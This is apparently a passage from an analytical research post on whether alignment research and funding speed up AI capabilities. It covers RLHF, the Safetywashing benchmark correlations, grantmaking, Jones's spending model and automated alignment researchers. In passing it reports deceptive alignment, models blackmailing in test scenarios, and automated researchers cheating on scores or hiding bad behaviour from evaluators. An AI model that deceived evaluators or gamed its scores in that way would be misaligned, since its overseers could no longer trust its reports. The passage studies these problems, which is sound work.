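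But the delay should apply to the benefits too. One commenter told Christiano that if other people would have done RLHF anyway, his work must have made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most science has its effect this way. That is a good reply, but doing RLHF sooner also brings the harm forward. If companies would have caught up on everything in three months, alignment researchers gained three months of safety knowledge and caused three months of extra investment, and the balance between the two is the same as for a longer delay.

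A short delay helps Christiano's case only if, without the early work on RLHF, companies would have produced the chatbot sooner than the safety research. They had a strong incentive to build a chatbot that people liked, and much less incentive to find out how a model might learn to mislead its raters. If the chatbot would have come three months later and the research three years later, RLHF looks much better than it does in the table. Some early results fit this description, such as the experience of training models on judgements that raters found difficult. But Christiano's admission that the more ambitious methods had to wait for larger models suggests that there were fewer such results than he had hoped.

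### From RLHF to the rest of the field

Even a very large accidental spillover looks smaller when divided by the whole field's spending. Safety funders spent about $0.1 billion a year from 2017 to 2022, or $0.6 billion in total. If RLHF caused $10 billion of extra investment and nothing else had any spillover, the field's average *k* was about 17. Habryka's weighting would raise it to between 50 and 80, still well below the stricter range of 200 to 500. This estimate excludes the scaling of GPT-3 and the founding of AI companies, which weren't side effects of alignment research in the same sense.

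RLHF is the usual example of alignment work advancing capabilities because its effect was so large. A funder who treated it as typical would greatly overestimate the spillover from most alignment work, including theory that no company has used.

It does cast doubt on researchers' ability to predict the spillover from their own work. Habryka recalled warning people before ChatGPT, including Christiano, that RLHF would make AI easier to sell. By his account, they answered that if it were so valuable, people interested in capabilities would already be working on it. He admitted he might have some details wrong. Defenders of Cotra's proposal used nearly the same argument in 2021, but companies had overlooked the value of RLHF.

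AI companies are less likely to overlook the next method like RLHF, because they now compete to improve how their models behave and have large teams working on it. An alignment researcher who finds a useful training method today is therefore probably only a little ahead of them, which reduces both the harm she can do by accident and the credit she can claim for finding it first. Christiano thinks RLHF research needs more than the alignment label to be good. He wants each project to address a failure that matters, such as a model that has information and doesn't give it to its users.

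## Whether safety progress can be told apart from capability progress

A funder has to decide on a project before anyone knows its spillover, and the history of RLHF suggests that researchers' own guesses about spillover are unreliable. Researchers have tried two ways to improve on those guesses. They have filled in a standard questionnaire about their work, and they have measured how closely safety scores correlate with general capability across many models. Both methods can help a funder spot projects that need a closer look, though neither gives a value for *k*.

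### Fifteen questions for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two new models that improve equally on a safety score, one with no gain in general capability and the other much more capable. To tell such cases apart, they want researchers to test a general ability as well, such as recognising ordinary images. In their data on image models, more accurate models were usually better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection with hardly any gain in accuracy.

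Their "X-risk sheet" is a questionnaire that authors fill in about their own paper. The first eight of its 15 questions are about how the work might prevent a catastrophe, and the last is for anything else the authors want to add. The other six are about capabilities:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How could it speed up capabilities or bring catastrophic risks closer?
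- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions?
- Does general intelligence or education strongly predict how good people are at the skill?
- Does the safety gain come with, or result from, some other advance in capabilities?

Authors write answers to the first two and tick a box for each of the others that applies. A tick is evidence of spillover, but no single answer is meant to be decisive.

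The boxes leave a lot to the authors' judgement. One of the paper's worked examples is a project on whether AI players behave morally in text-based adventure games. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers changed a popular software library so that GPT-2 could generate text more efficiently. They admitted that this contributed to capabilities research, but left the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. They were probably right, but people dispute the same kind of claim when it is made about RLHF.

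The sheet would have given RLHF's developers a useful warning about their method. Its list of general goals includes helpfulness and carrying out instructions, so they would have had to tick that box. Measuring general abilities might have falsely reassured them, because RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests. Most of the spillover that critics blame on RLHF came through customers and investors, which a test of the model can't detect.

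### One completed sheet

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, filled in the sheet for a method of reading and changing what goes on inside a language model. They give the model prompts that involve, for example, honesty, record its internal activity, and look for a pattern that goes with being honest. They can then watch for the pattern, or strengthen it to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the paper's authors. Some of their answers, in short:

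| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How is the work meant to reduce existential risk? | It gives people ways to read and control an AI's "mind". |
| Which dangers does it directly affect? | Mainly deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to be aligned until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals. |
| How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | The underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour, so the model doesn't become more capable in any broad way. |
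| How could it speed up capabilities or bring risks closer? | People may worry less about deceptive alignment, and developers or countries may then race harder. |

The third answer is useful because other people can check it by testing the same model with and without the nudge and seeing whether its general abilities change. The fourth is candid, but nobody can measure the effect it describes. It also leaves out the more ordinary possibility that companies use the method to make their products behave better and sell more of them. Authors who want to publish a safety paper have little reason to search hard for such effects, and the sheet includes no later check on whether they were right.

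The paper also reports that the method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. A year later, several of the same researchers found that more capable models nearly always score higher on TruthfulQA. The method may still have improved honesty, since the underlying model stayed the same. But a company could also raise its score by training a bigger model, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether safety or capabilities improved.

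### How the Safetywashing study worked

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is that later study. Its title is the researchers' term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They used three steps to identify which safety tests make this easy.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
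2. They used principal component analysis to find the set of weights, PC₁, that best separates the models. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its test results, so the score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety test, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

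For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.8, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The general tests in the study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.4 low.

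| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a proxy for human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.78 |
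| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

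About half of the safety tests studied correlated highly with general capability. Results were similar for the computing power used in training, so a company could raise many of these scores by spending more on training. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39 one time in 20. The strong correlations are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the weaker ones may be.

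Small differences between test questions can reverse the correlation between safety scores and capabilities. Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capabilities. Other BBQ questions do contain the answer, which makes them closer to reading comprehension, and their correlation was 0.77. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on the answerable questions as a safety measure.

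Calibration is a more exact example of the same problem. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability estimates, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.05, where lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of the calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

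The study recommends that anyone who proposes a safety test report its correlation with capability, and that researchers design tests where this correlation is low. It also recommends that companies claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved more than capability progress would explain. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, adds that safety researchers should let capabilities researchers handle the problems that bigger models will solve. It also expresses hope for training methods that make safety improve automatically as models become more capable.

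### Later results

Later studies used newer models and different tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. Adding newer models, for a total of 40, shrank the correlation to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 at first and 0.34 with 41 models. Both changes could be due to chance.

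Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks less well. The newer figures suggest that this is no longer true, but the two studies used different jailbreak tests, so this is only weak evidence of a trend. We would expect such a trend if companies had given their best recent models more safety training.

Wang and colleagues also looked at correlations between capability and safety among models from the same developer. These were positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged close to zero. Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that a developer's choices affect safety a good deal, though the study included only a few models from each developer.

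Their study also shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

The result for BBQ has held up better. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them safety tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, but accuracy on it correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Safety tests with the same label, such as "bias", also often ranked models quite differently, so a single correlation for a whole area of safety can hide large differences between its tests.

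*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by LMArena rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers. Ren and colleagues had treated an earlier version of the same ratings as a test of alignment, so researchers can use such votes as evidence of either safety or capability progress.

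### From correlation to spillover

These correlations show how safety scores differ between more and less capable models. They don't measure spillover, which is how much safety research increases capabilities. Bigger models avoid more misconceptions, but that doesn't mean research on misconceptions makes models bigger or more capable. Zou and colleagues, for example, raised a model's TruthfulQA score without retraining it.

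A high correlation is still a reason to watch what researchers do. If funders reward higher scores, and the easiest way to get one is to build a better model, some researchers will do that and call it safety work. Ren and colleagues say something like this happened in research on how well image models handle blurred or noisy pictures. Early researchers used measures that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later ones moved away from them over time.

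In the break-even model, a high correlation mainly lowers *a*, the benefit of 1% more safety spending, because capability progress may solve the problem without any help. But there are several reasons not to count on this:

- **Rankings don't show how good the scores are.** If ten models score from 10% to 19% in exact order of capability, the correlation is 1, and the best model still gets four questions in five wrong.
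- **Correlations change.** The authors' post notes that TruthfulQA followed capability less closely among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy could also start to improve with capability.
- **Better models may also have had more safety training.** A commenter on the post pointed out that capable models tend to be newer, so the correlation might reflect safety research rather than capability. One of the authors agreed that the figures don't show cause and effect, and thought it made most sense to compare models trained with the same methods.

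If safety research produced part of the improvement in scores, a funder who stopped paying for it because "scale will solve this" would remove one cause of that improvement.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that research on the problem is useful. A test of something irrelevant would also have a low correlation, and so might a test that nearly every model passes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a widely used collection of safety tests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, which Ren and colleagues had used for their jailbreak tests, still separated the models but seemed to measure several different things. For example, a model's tendency to answer direct harmful requests was partly distinct from its tendency to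 reproduce copyrighted text. A higher overall HarmBench score might therefore reflect improvement only on the copyright part.

Such weaknesses are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. About 68% relied on a single exchange with the model, although people increasingly use AI for long tasks.

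The best way to measure spillover in advance is probably to apply a method to a model and see what happens to its general abilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. This would catch a large direct effect but could easily miss one that is small and widely shared. Suppose a $1 million project produces a method that makes all training and research at the frontier developers 0.1% more effective for a year. If they spend $60 billion a year, that is worth $60 million, and *k* is 60. The break-even *k* on a fair comparison of the budgets was between 40 and 120, even with *a* equal to *b*, so this spillover is large enough to matter.

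But no ordinary test would detect a 0.1% gain in efficiency. If a model answers about 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, far more than the gain would change it. Few alignment methods spread to every developer, so most projects with no measurable effect probably do have a small *k*. A funder would have to judge how likely a method is to spread, because the experiment doesn't measure that.

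### How one fund screens its grants

Writing in a personal capacity, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety research among other things, told a worried donor that nobody could honestly promise that a donation would be net positive. The grantmaker said the most obvious way for the fund to do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety. The grantmaker didn't think anyone could be more than about 60% or 70% confident that any action meant to improve the long-term future would turn out well.

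Judging by the grantmaker's account, the fund has no fixed limit on spillover into capabilities. Its staff consider a project's capability effects alongside its possible benefits, and they differ on how much weight to give those effects. The grantmaker thought they were probably more careful than most large funders with similar aims. But a donor with good judgement and good projects to choose from could probably do better alone if their main concern was avoiding spillover. The fund's staff were also more hopeful than many LessWrong readers about alignment work on current kinds of AI, which the grantmaker expected to have more spillover than other approaches.

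The grantmaker rarely assessed alignment grants directly, but did raise concerns that the fund's grants in general might cause harm. Possibly none of those concerns were about capabilities, and more were about a person's conduct or professional integrity. Another participant argued, much as Christiano does, that the worst capability effects came almost entirely from community members who worked directly on capabilities. The grantmaker mostly agreed, but named RLHF as the strongest candidate for an exception and was also somewhat worried about Constitutional AI.

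The grantmaker compared a fund's grants to coin flips weighted slightly toward good outcomes. If 100 grants each have an independent 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the fund has about a 97% chance of doing good overall. But one very harmful grant could cancel out all the good ones, and the outcomes aren't independent, because the same people choose the grants on the same assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, many of the grants could do harm by speeding up AI.

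The fund hadn't tracked past harm well either. The grantmaker couldn't name its ten worst grants or estimate the damage they had done, though the fund was working on this. Without records of past harm, neither the fund nor its donors can tell how often its judgements about spillover are right.

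## Whether more money would produce more safety

The budget argument assumes that doubling the alignment budget would roughly double the alignment effort. That requires the field to find people to hire, experienced researchers to supervise them, and computers and models for them to work with. The new money also has to fund work that companies wouldn't have done anyway.

### How much money the field can use

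The number of full-time safety workers grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, according to EA Crux Project. At that rate, the workforce doubles in about two years, but a rich donor or a government can double the budget much faster. Suppose the budget doubles and the workforce still grows by only 40% over the next year. If newcomers are half as productive as existing workers, the field does 20% more useful work with twice the money.

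If doubling the money produces 20% more work, then 1% more money produces about 0.26% more work. With *a* equal to *b* and a fair comparison of the budgets, the break-even spillover *k* would fall from between 40 and 120 to between about 10 and 32, which is still far above the spillover of an ordinary project. Slow growth therefore makes extra money less useful without making it harmful. The example also slightly understates what extra money produces, because money that the field can't use this year can pay for researchers next year.

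Some groups seem to be short of money rather than people. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague, which had received roughly $2 million in its history, had more funding in 2026 and was growing "reasonably fast", according to a comment on *What just happened?*. There are also qualified people outside the alignment field. Another commenter guessed that 90% of Anthropic's people work on capabilities, and that most of them would have worked on alignment if safety-minded people had refused to do capabilities work. But a nonprofit would have to compete with Anthropic's salaries to hire them, so each hire may cost much more than the field's current average.

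Supervisors may be harder to add than researchers. A third commenter said that when Redwood Research began working on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI systems so that they can't do serious harm even if they try, junior researchers copied the work without fully understanding why Redwood was doing it. Small grants and short training programmes pushed them to start building things on their third day. The commenter thought they should have spent six weeks reading and writing out their thoughts, then two weeks proposing experiments for AI companies, which Redwood could have passed on to them. Instead, many of them "kinda wasted their time". This is one person's impression, but a grant could plausibly add a project without adding much research if it pays a newcomer's salary and nobody pays an experienced researcher to talk her out of bad ideas.

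With more money, a university team can rent more chips, but it still needs a company's permission to study an unreleased model or how the company trains it. Sam Marks of Anthropic says one of his favourite proposals is to require AI companies to give substantial computing power to research that they then make public. Such a requirement could help some projects more than a larger grant would.

### When a company would have done the work anyway

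Marks also says that alignment work on commercial products "often funges with capabilities work". He means that a company can move researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety onto the alignment work when it needs to.

For example, a company might need four people to stop its chatbot from flattering users. If four safety researchers take on the work, the company's other engineers stay on capabilities. Without them, the company would move four engineers over from capabilities, and the chatbot would end up about as well behaved. The safety researchers' net effect is therefore to add four engineers' worth of capabilities research.

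The same thing can happen to an outside funder. Suppose a $1 million grant pays for a fix that a company would otherwise have paid for, and the company spends 90% of what it saves on capabilities. The grant has bought no safety, so its break-even is zero, and it does slight harm even though *k* is only 0.9, far below a break-even of 40.

Substitution will be partial in most cases. If the company would have done 80% of the work anyway, the break-even falls from 40–120 to 8–24, and the grant still does good. At a break-even of 40, the grant does harm only if the company would have done more than about 98% of the work anyway. If *a* is a tenth of *b*, that threshold is about 82%. So substitution mostly wastes money, though on a pessimistic view of alignment research it can also do harm.

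Marks sees reasons for safety researchers to work on products. They may notice simple improvements that others miss, learn how training actually changes a model, and get practice at deploying safety methods quickly. He would like staff who can do both safety research and product work to alternate between them.

Marks thinks someone who wants to improve the world is very unlikely to do it best by speeding up their favourite AI developer. He considers several other options substantially better: independent organisations such as METR, Redwood Research, TruthfulAI and Transluce, the American and British governments' AI institutes, and safety teams at AI developers. He thinks some people on those safety teams should perhaps leave for the outside organisations, but he would decide that case by case. Marks leads a safety team, so he has some interest in recommending the last option, but most of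 the options are outside the company he works for. His list also fits the argument about substitution. A company has little reason to pay for published evidence that its own model is dangerous, so an outside evaluator is less likely to be doing work the company would otherwise have done itself.

### Public money

Governments could multiply the alignment budget many times over, but one researcher in a LessWrong discussion about alignment funding said they would choose no funding over public funding.

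The researcher argued that politicians can't tell good alignment work from bad. They would either divide the money for political reasons or defer to recognized experts, and typical researchers, rather than the best ones, decide who is recognized. A flood of money would attract people whose projects are about alignment in name only. Once those people made up 90% of the field, they would set its standards and award its grants. Good researchers might still get paid, but they would have trouble finding one another, and newcomers would learn from the wrong people.

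The researcher's example was cancer, where generous funding seems to have lowered the share of clinical trials that succeed. They thought it plausible that a tenfold cut in funding would leave the benefits roughly the same. That would be true only if nine-tenths of the money achieves almost nothing, which is a much stronger claim than that few trials succeed. For example, if 100 trials produce ten treatments and 1,000 produce 30, the success rate falls from 10% to 3%, but patients have three times as many treatments.

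Alignment researchers have no test as good as the trials that show cancer researchers whether a drug works, so the researcher expected the damage to be worse in alignment. Leaving capabilities aside, they expected a large injection of public money to do less than a tenth of the good that simple multiplication suggests, and weren't sure it would do any. Counting the capabilities research it would also speed up, they thought the result would be "pretty robustly negative".

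One respondent pointed to machine learning, a huge field that still makes good progress even though, the respondent believed, it is largely publicly funded. The respondent suggested that experiments and top conferences, which reject about three-quarters of papers, help filter out weak work, and that research such as interpretability could benefit from the same discipline. The researcher answered that people can foresee the problems that have good feedback, and that the problems most likely to kill everyone are those without it. If public money moved the whole alignment field towards what is easy to test, the most dangerous problems would get less attention.

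Another participant thought the simplest assumption was that more secure jobs mean more people working on the problem. France pays for many permanent research posts, and French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. Someone objected that mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

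The machine learning comparison is a good answer to the claim that public money ruins research fields in general, but a weaker one to the concern about capability effects, because those effects would come from machine learning itself. Most of the researcher's complaint, however, applies to any large sum, public or private, spent by people who don't understand the subject. One participant who had spoken to several private funders said that they also judge proposals mostly by superficial signs. A commenter on *What just happened?* imagined Anthropic giving away $5 billion in a year and expected it to go to people who already had status or good connections. Governments can hire specialists to spend their money, and Marks's list of good places to work includes two government institutes.

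### How much a selfish country should spend

Economists can ask how much safety spending would be worthwhile even without knowing who would do the work. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers a person who cares only about herself.

1. She has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*.
2. After a period of *T* years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If it doesn't, the danger is over.
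3. She chooses *x* to maximise *u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*. Here *u* is her satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of her life, and *β* discounts the future.
4. At the best *x*, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much to her as one more dollar of consumption, so *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*.

If *s* is the share of income that she spends on safety, the last equation can be rearranged as

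*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *v* is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million and yearly consumption per person is about $56,000, so *v* is about 180. Jones takes the risk *δ* to be 1%. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and he assumes it is at least 0.01, which would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so she should spend about 1.8% of her income. For the United States as a whole, that is more than $500 billion a year.

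A later extension of the model uses foreign-aid budgets to estimate how much countries value strangers' lives, and raises the 1.8% to 4%. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the far future.

The figure of 0.01 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. In his full model, Jones replaces it with two other assumptions: half of the risk can be removed, and spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable part. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left of that part. The model's baseline answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

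| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Only 20% of the risk can be removed | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk can be removed | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The risk is 0.5% without any spending | 8.3% | 0.39% |

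In Jones's model, the best amount to spend can fall when spending is very effective, because less money is needed. When spending is ineffective, the best amount drops abruptly to zero. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the country should spend 7.2% of GDP, but if it would remove less than about 15%, the country should spend nothing. Jones ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

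The recommended amounts also look too high under the model's own assumptions. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $85,000. The model seems to compare the benefit with the loss of one year's consumption, although people pay for ten years. Counting all ten years would lower the first estimate from 1.8% to about 0.18%, and the baseline estimate from 15.8% to zero. A risk of 5%, the lower of two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that he cites, would still justify spending 8.3% of GDP.

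Even 0.18% of American GDP is about $54 billion a year, roughly 100 times the worldwide total for outside safety funding and company safety staff. Justifying much smaller sums doesn't require the model's guesses about spending a year's GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Adding $150 million, which would double outside safety funding, would be worth it if it lowered the chance of them all dying by about one in 23 million.

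That is a very low bar, but it is only a test of value for money. The model assumes that safety spending can only lower the risk, so it leaves out spillover. If alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI more than it makes that AI safer, the next $0.15 billion of research would raise the risk and would not be worth having even for free.

### Research by AI systems

If AI systems can do alignment research, the supply of human researchers matters less, and money can buy more work almost immediately. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI systems can do such research on ten faults, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

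For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the copies could see one another's scores and code. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

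(new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The overall score was a geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model's result on even one of them. The scoring program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

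The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten faults. For every fault, the top method also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the automated researchers achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans achieved 20%.

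The contest was uneven, and the paper doesn't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents could try a method, see its score and try again, but the humans submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead may be luck. In a second experiment, which is more informative about what humans add, 30 automated runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

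An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours, though this excludes the cost of the chips. At these prices a small funder could pay for thousands of experiments. But companies already test for the faults on the list and want to fix them, so this is also where outside money is most likely to replace a company's own.

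Outsiders also couldn't have run the paper's most realistic test, because it used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic had. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, spent about 60 hours improving that version and raised its alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full training scored 72%. This result gives some support to Marks's plan to use each generation of AI to align the next, though the score covers only the same ten faults.

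### Whether capabilities research gains more

Little in this procedure is specific to safety. Someone who replaced the honesty tests with mathematics tests would have an automated capabilities researcher, and capabilities teams have far more chips to run it on. The gap between safety and capabilities is much larger in spending than in staff, so safety will fall further behind if progress starts to depend on how many automated researchers each side can afford to run.

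Safety research may also be harder to automate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says this is because safety is harder to measure, since a model may hide its bad behaviour and make a safety method look successful. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the difference might be permanent, because companies can always check capability progress against concrete results, such as revenue or chip production, while alignment progress depends in the end on fallible human judgement. A company can also recover from a failed capabilities project and try again, which may not be possible after a failure of alignment.

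Chen and colleagues accept part of this. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but some serious faults may appear only after an AI has been working for days. They worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was harmless in itself, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but an AI that hid its cheating better would be much harder to use.

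*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which nobody is cheating. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check, such as judging whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe. Automated researchers could keep making the same kind of mistake, and neither they nor the humans would notice. People would be confident in a model that wasn't aligned. Extra money could make this worse by funding more convincing reports than anyone has time to examine.

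Small differences in how much automation speeds up each kind of research could matter a great deal. Suppose again that dangerous AI is 25 years away and reliable protection is 30 years away. If automation makes both kinds of research three times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in about 8 years and protection in 10, so the period without protection shrinks from five years to less than two. If capabilities research becomes three times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, protection takes 15 years and that period grows to nearly seven.

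Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to find out by comparing how much AI speeds up their safety and capabilities teams, using staff surveys, tests and, where possible, randomised trials.

Good tests may become scarcer than researchers, because automated researchers can't work on a fault that has no test. Chen and colleagues suggest building systems that turn a few examples of a new fault into a reliable test for it. Paying someone to build these systems would probably add more safety than paying someone to devise another training method. The work would still have some spillover into capabilities, since companies could also train their models on such tests.

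## Whether safety research brings deployment forward or holds it back

A developer that finds dangerous faults when testing a model may decide not to release it. If researchers then fix those faults, the developer may release it after all. Safety research can therefore delay a release or bring it forward, and an earlier release can do harm even if the research has made the system safer.

### A developer with a limit on risk

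Suppose developers deploy a system once they think its risk of catastrophe has fallen below a level they accept. That level is probably higher than society should accept, because the developer gets much of the profit if things go well, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no share in the company. Many of those who would lose from it haven't been born yet.

For example, a developer that accepts a risk of up to 10% withholds a system with a 20% risk, so nobody bears any risk from it. If researchers then cut the risk to 8%, the developer deploys the system, and the risk that people bear rises from zero to 8% even though the system is safer.

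A developer that accepts a 25% risk would have deployed the system anyway, so the same research cuts the risk people bear from 20% to 8%.

| Risk the developer accepts | Risk people bear without the research | Risk people bear with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 8% |
| 25% | 20% | 8% |

A researcher usually doesn't know how much risk the developer will accept. Suppose she thinks the limit is either 10% or 25%, and that her work would add eight percentage points of risk if it is 10% and remove 12 if it is 25%. She should then expect her work to increase risk only if she is more than 60% sure that the limit is 10%.

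That calculation assumes the developer estimates the risk correctly. Someone building a household robot might fix the everyday accidents that put customers off but not a rarer, much worse fault. Research might then lower the developer's estimate from 20% to 8%, but the real risk only from 20% to 18%. This adds 18 percentage points of risk if the developer deploys the robot but would otherwise have held back, and removes two if the developer would have deployed it anyway. On balance, the research does harm if there is more than a 10% chance that the developer would have held back without it.

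A withheld system also doesn't stay withheld forever. If a rival would have deployed a similar one six months later at a 20% risk, making the first one safe enough to deploy at 8% could help, provided the rival uses the same method. If two more years of research would have brought the risk down to 2%, deploying early at 8% adds six percentage points of risk. The 8% should therefore be compared with the risk at which somebody would eventually have deployed such a system.

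In the break-even model, research that only gets a dangerous system past the developer's limit makes *a*, the benefit of more safety spending, negative, so it does harm even if its spillover *k* is zero. Wei Dai's argument about legible problems is a version of this, in which company leaders delay deployment only over problems they understand.

### Risk compensation

People often take more risks with a system when it becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though drivers may take years to change their habits.

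*Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI developer. Other people do the safety work first, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy.

1. *C* is the capability the developer chooses and *S* is the amount of safety work. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it.
2. If everyone survives, the outcome is worth *C* + *L* to the developer, where *L* is the value of life without the AI. A catastrophe is worth zero.
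3. The developer maximises e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *L*). The best choice is *C* = *S* − *L*, or no deployment at all if *S* is smaller than *L*.

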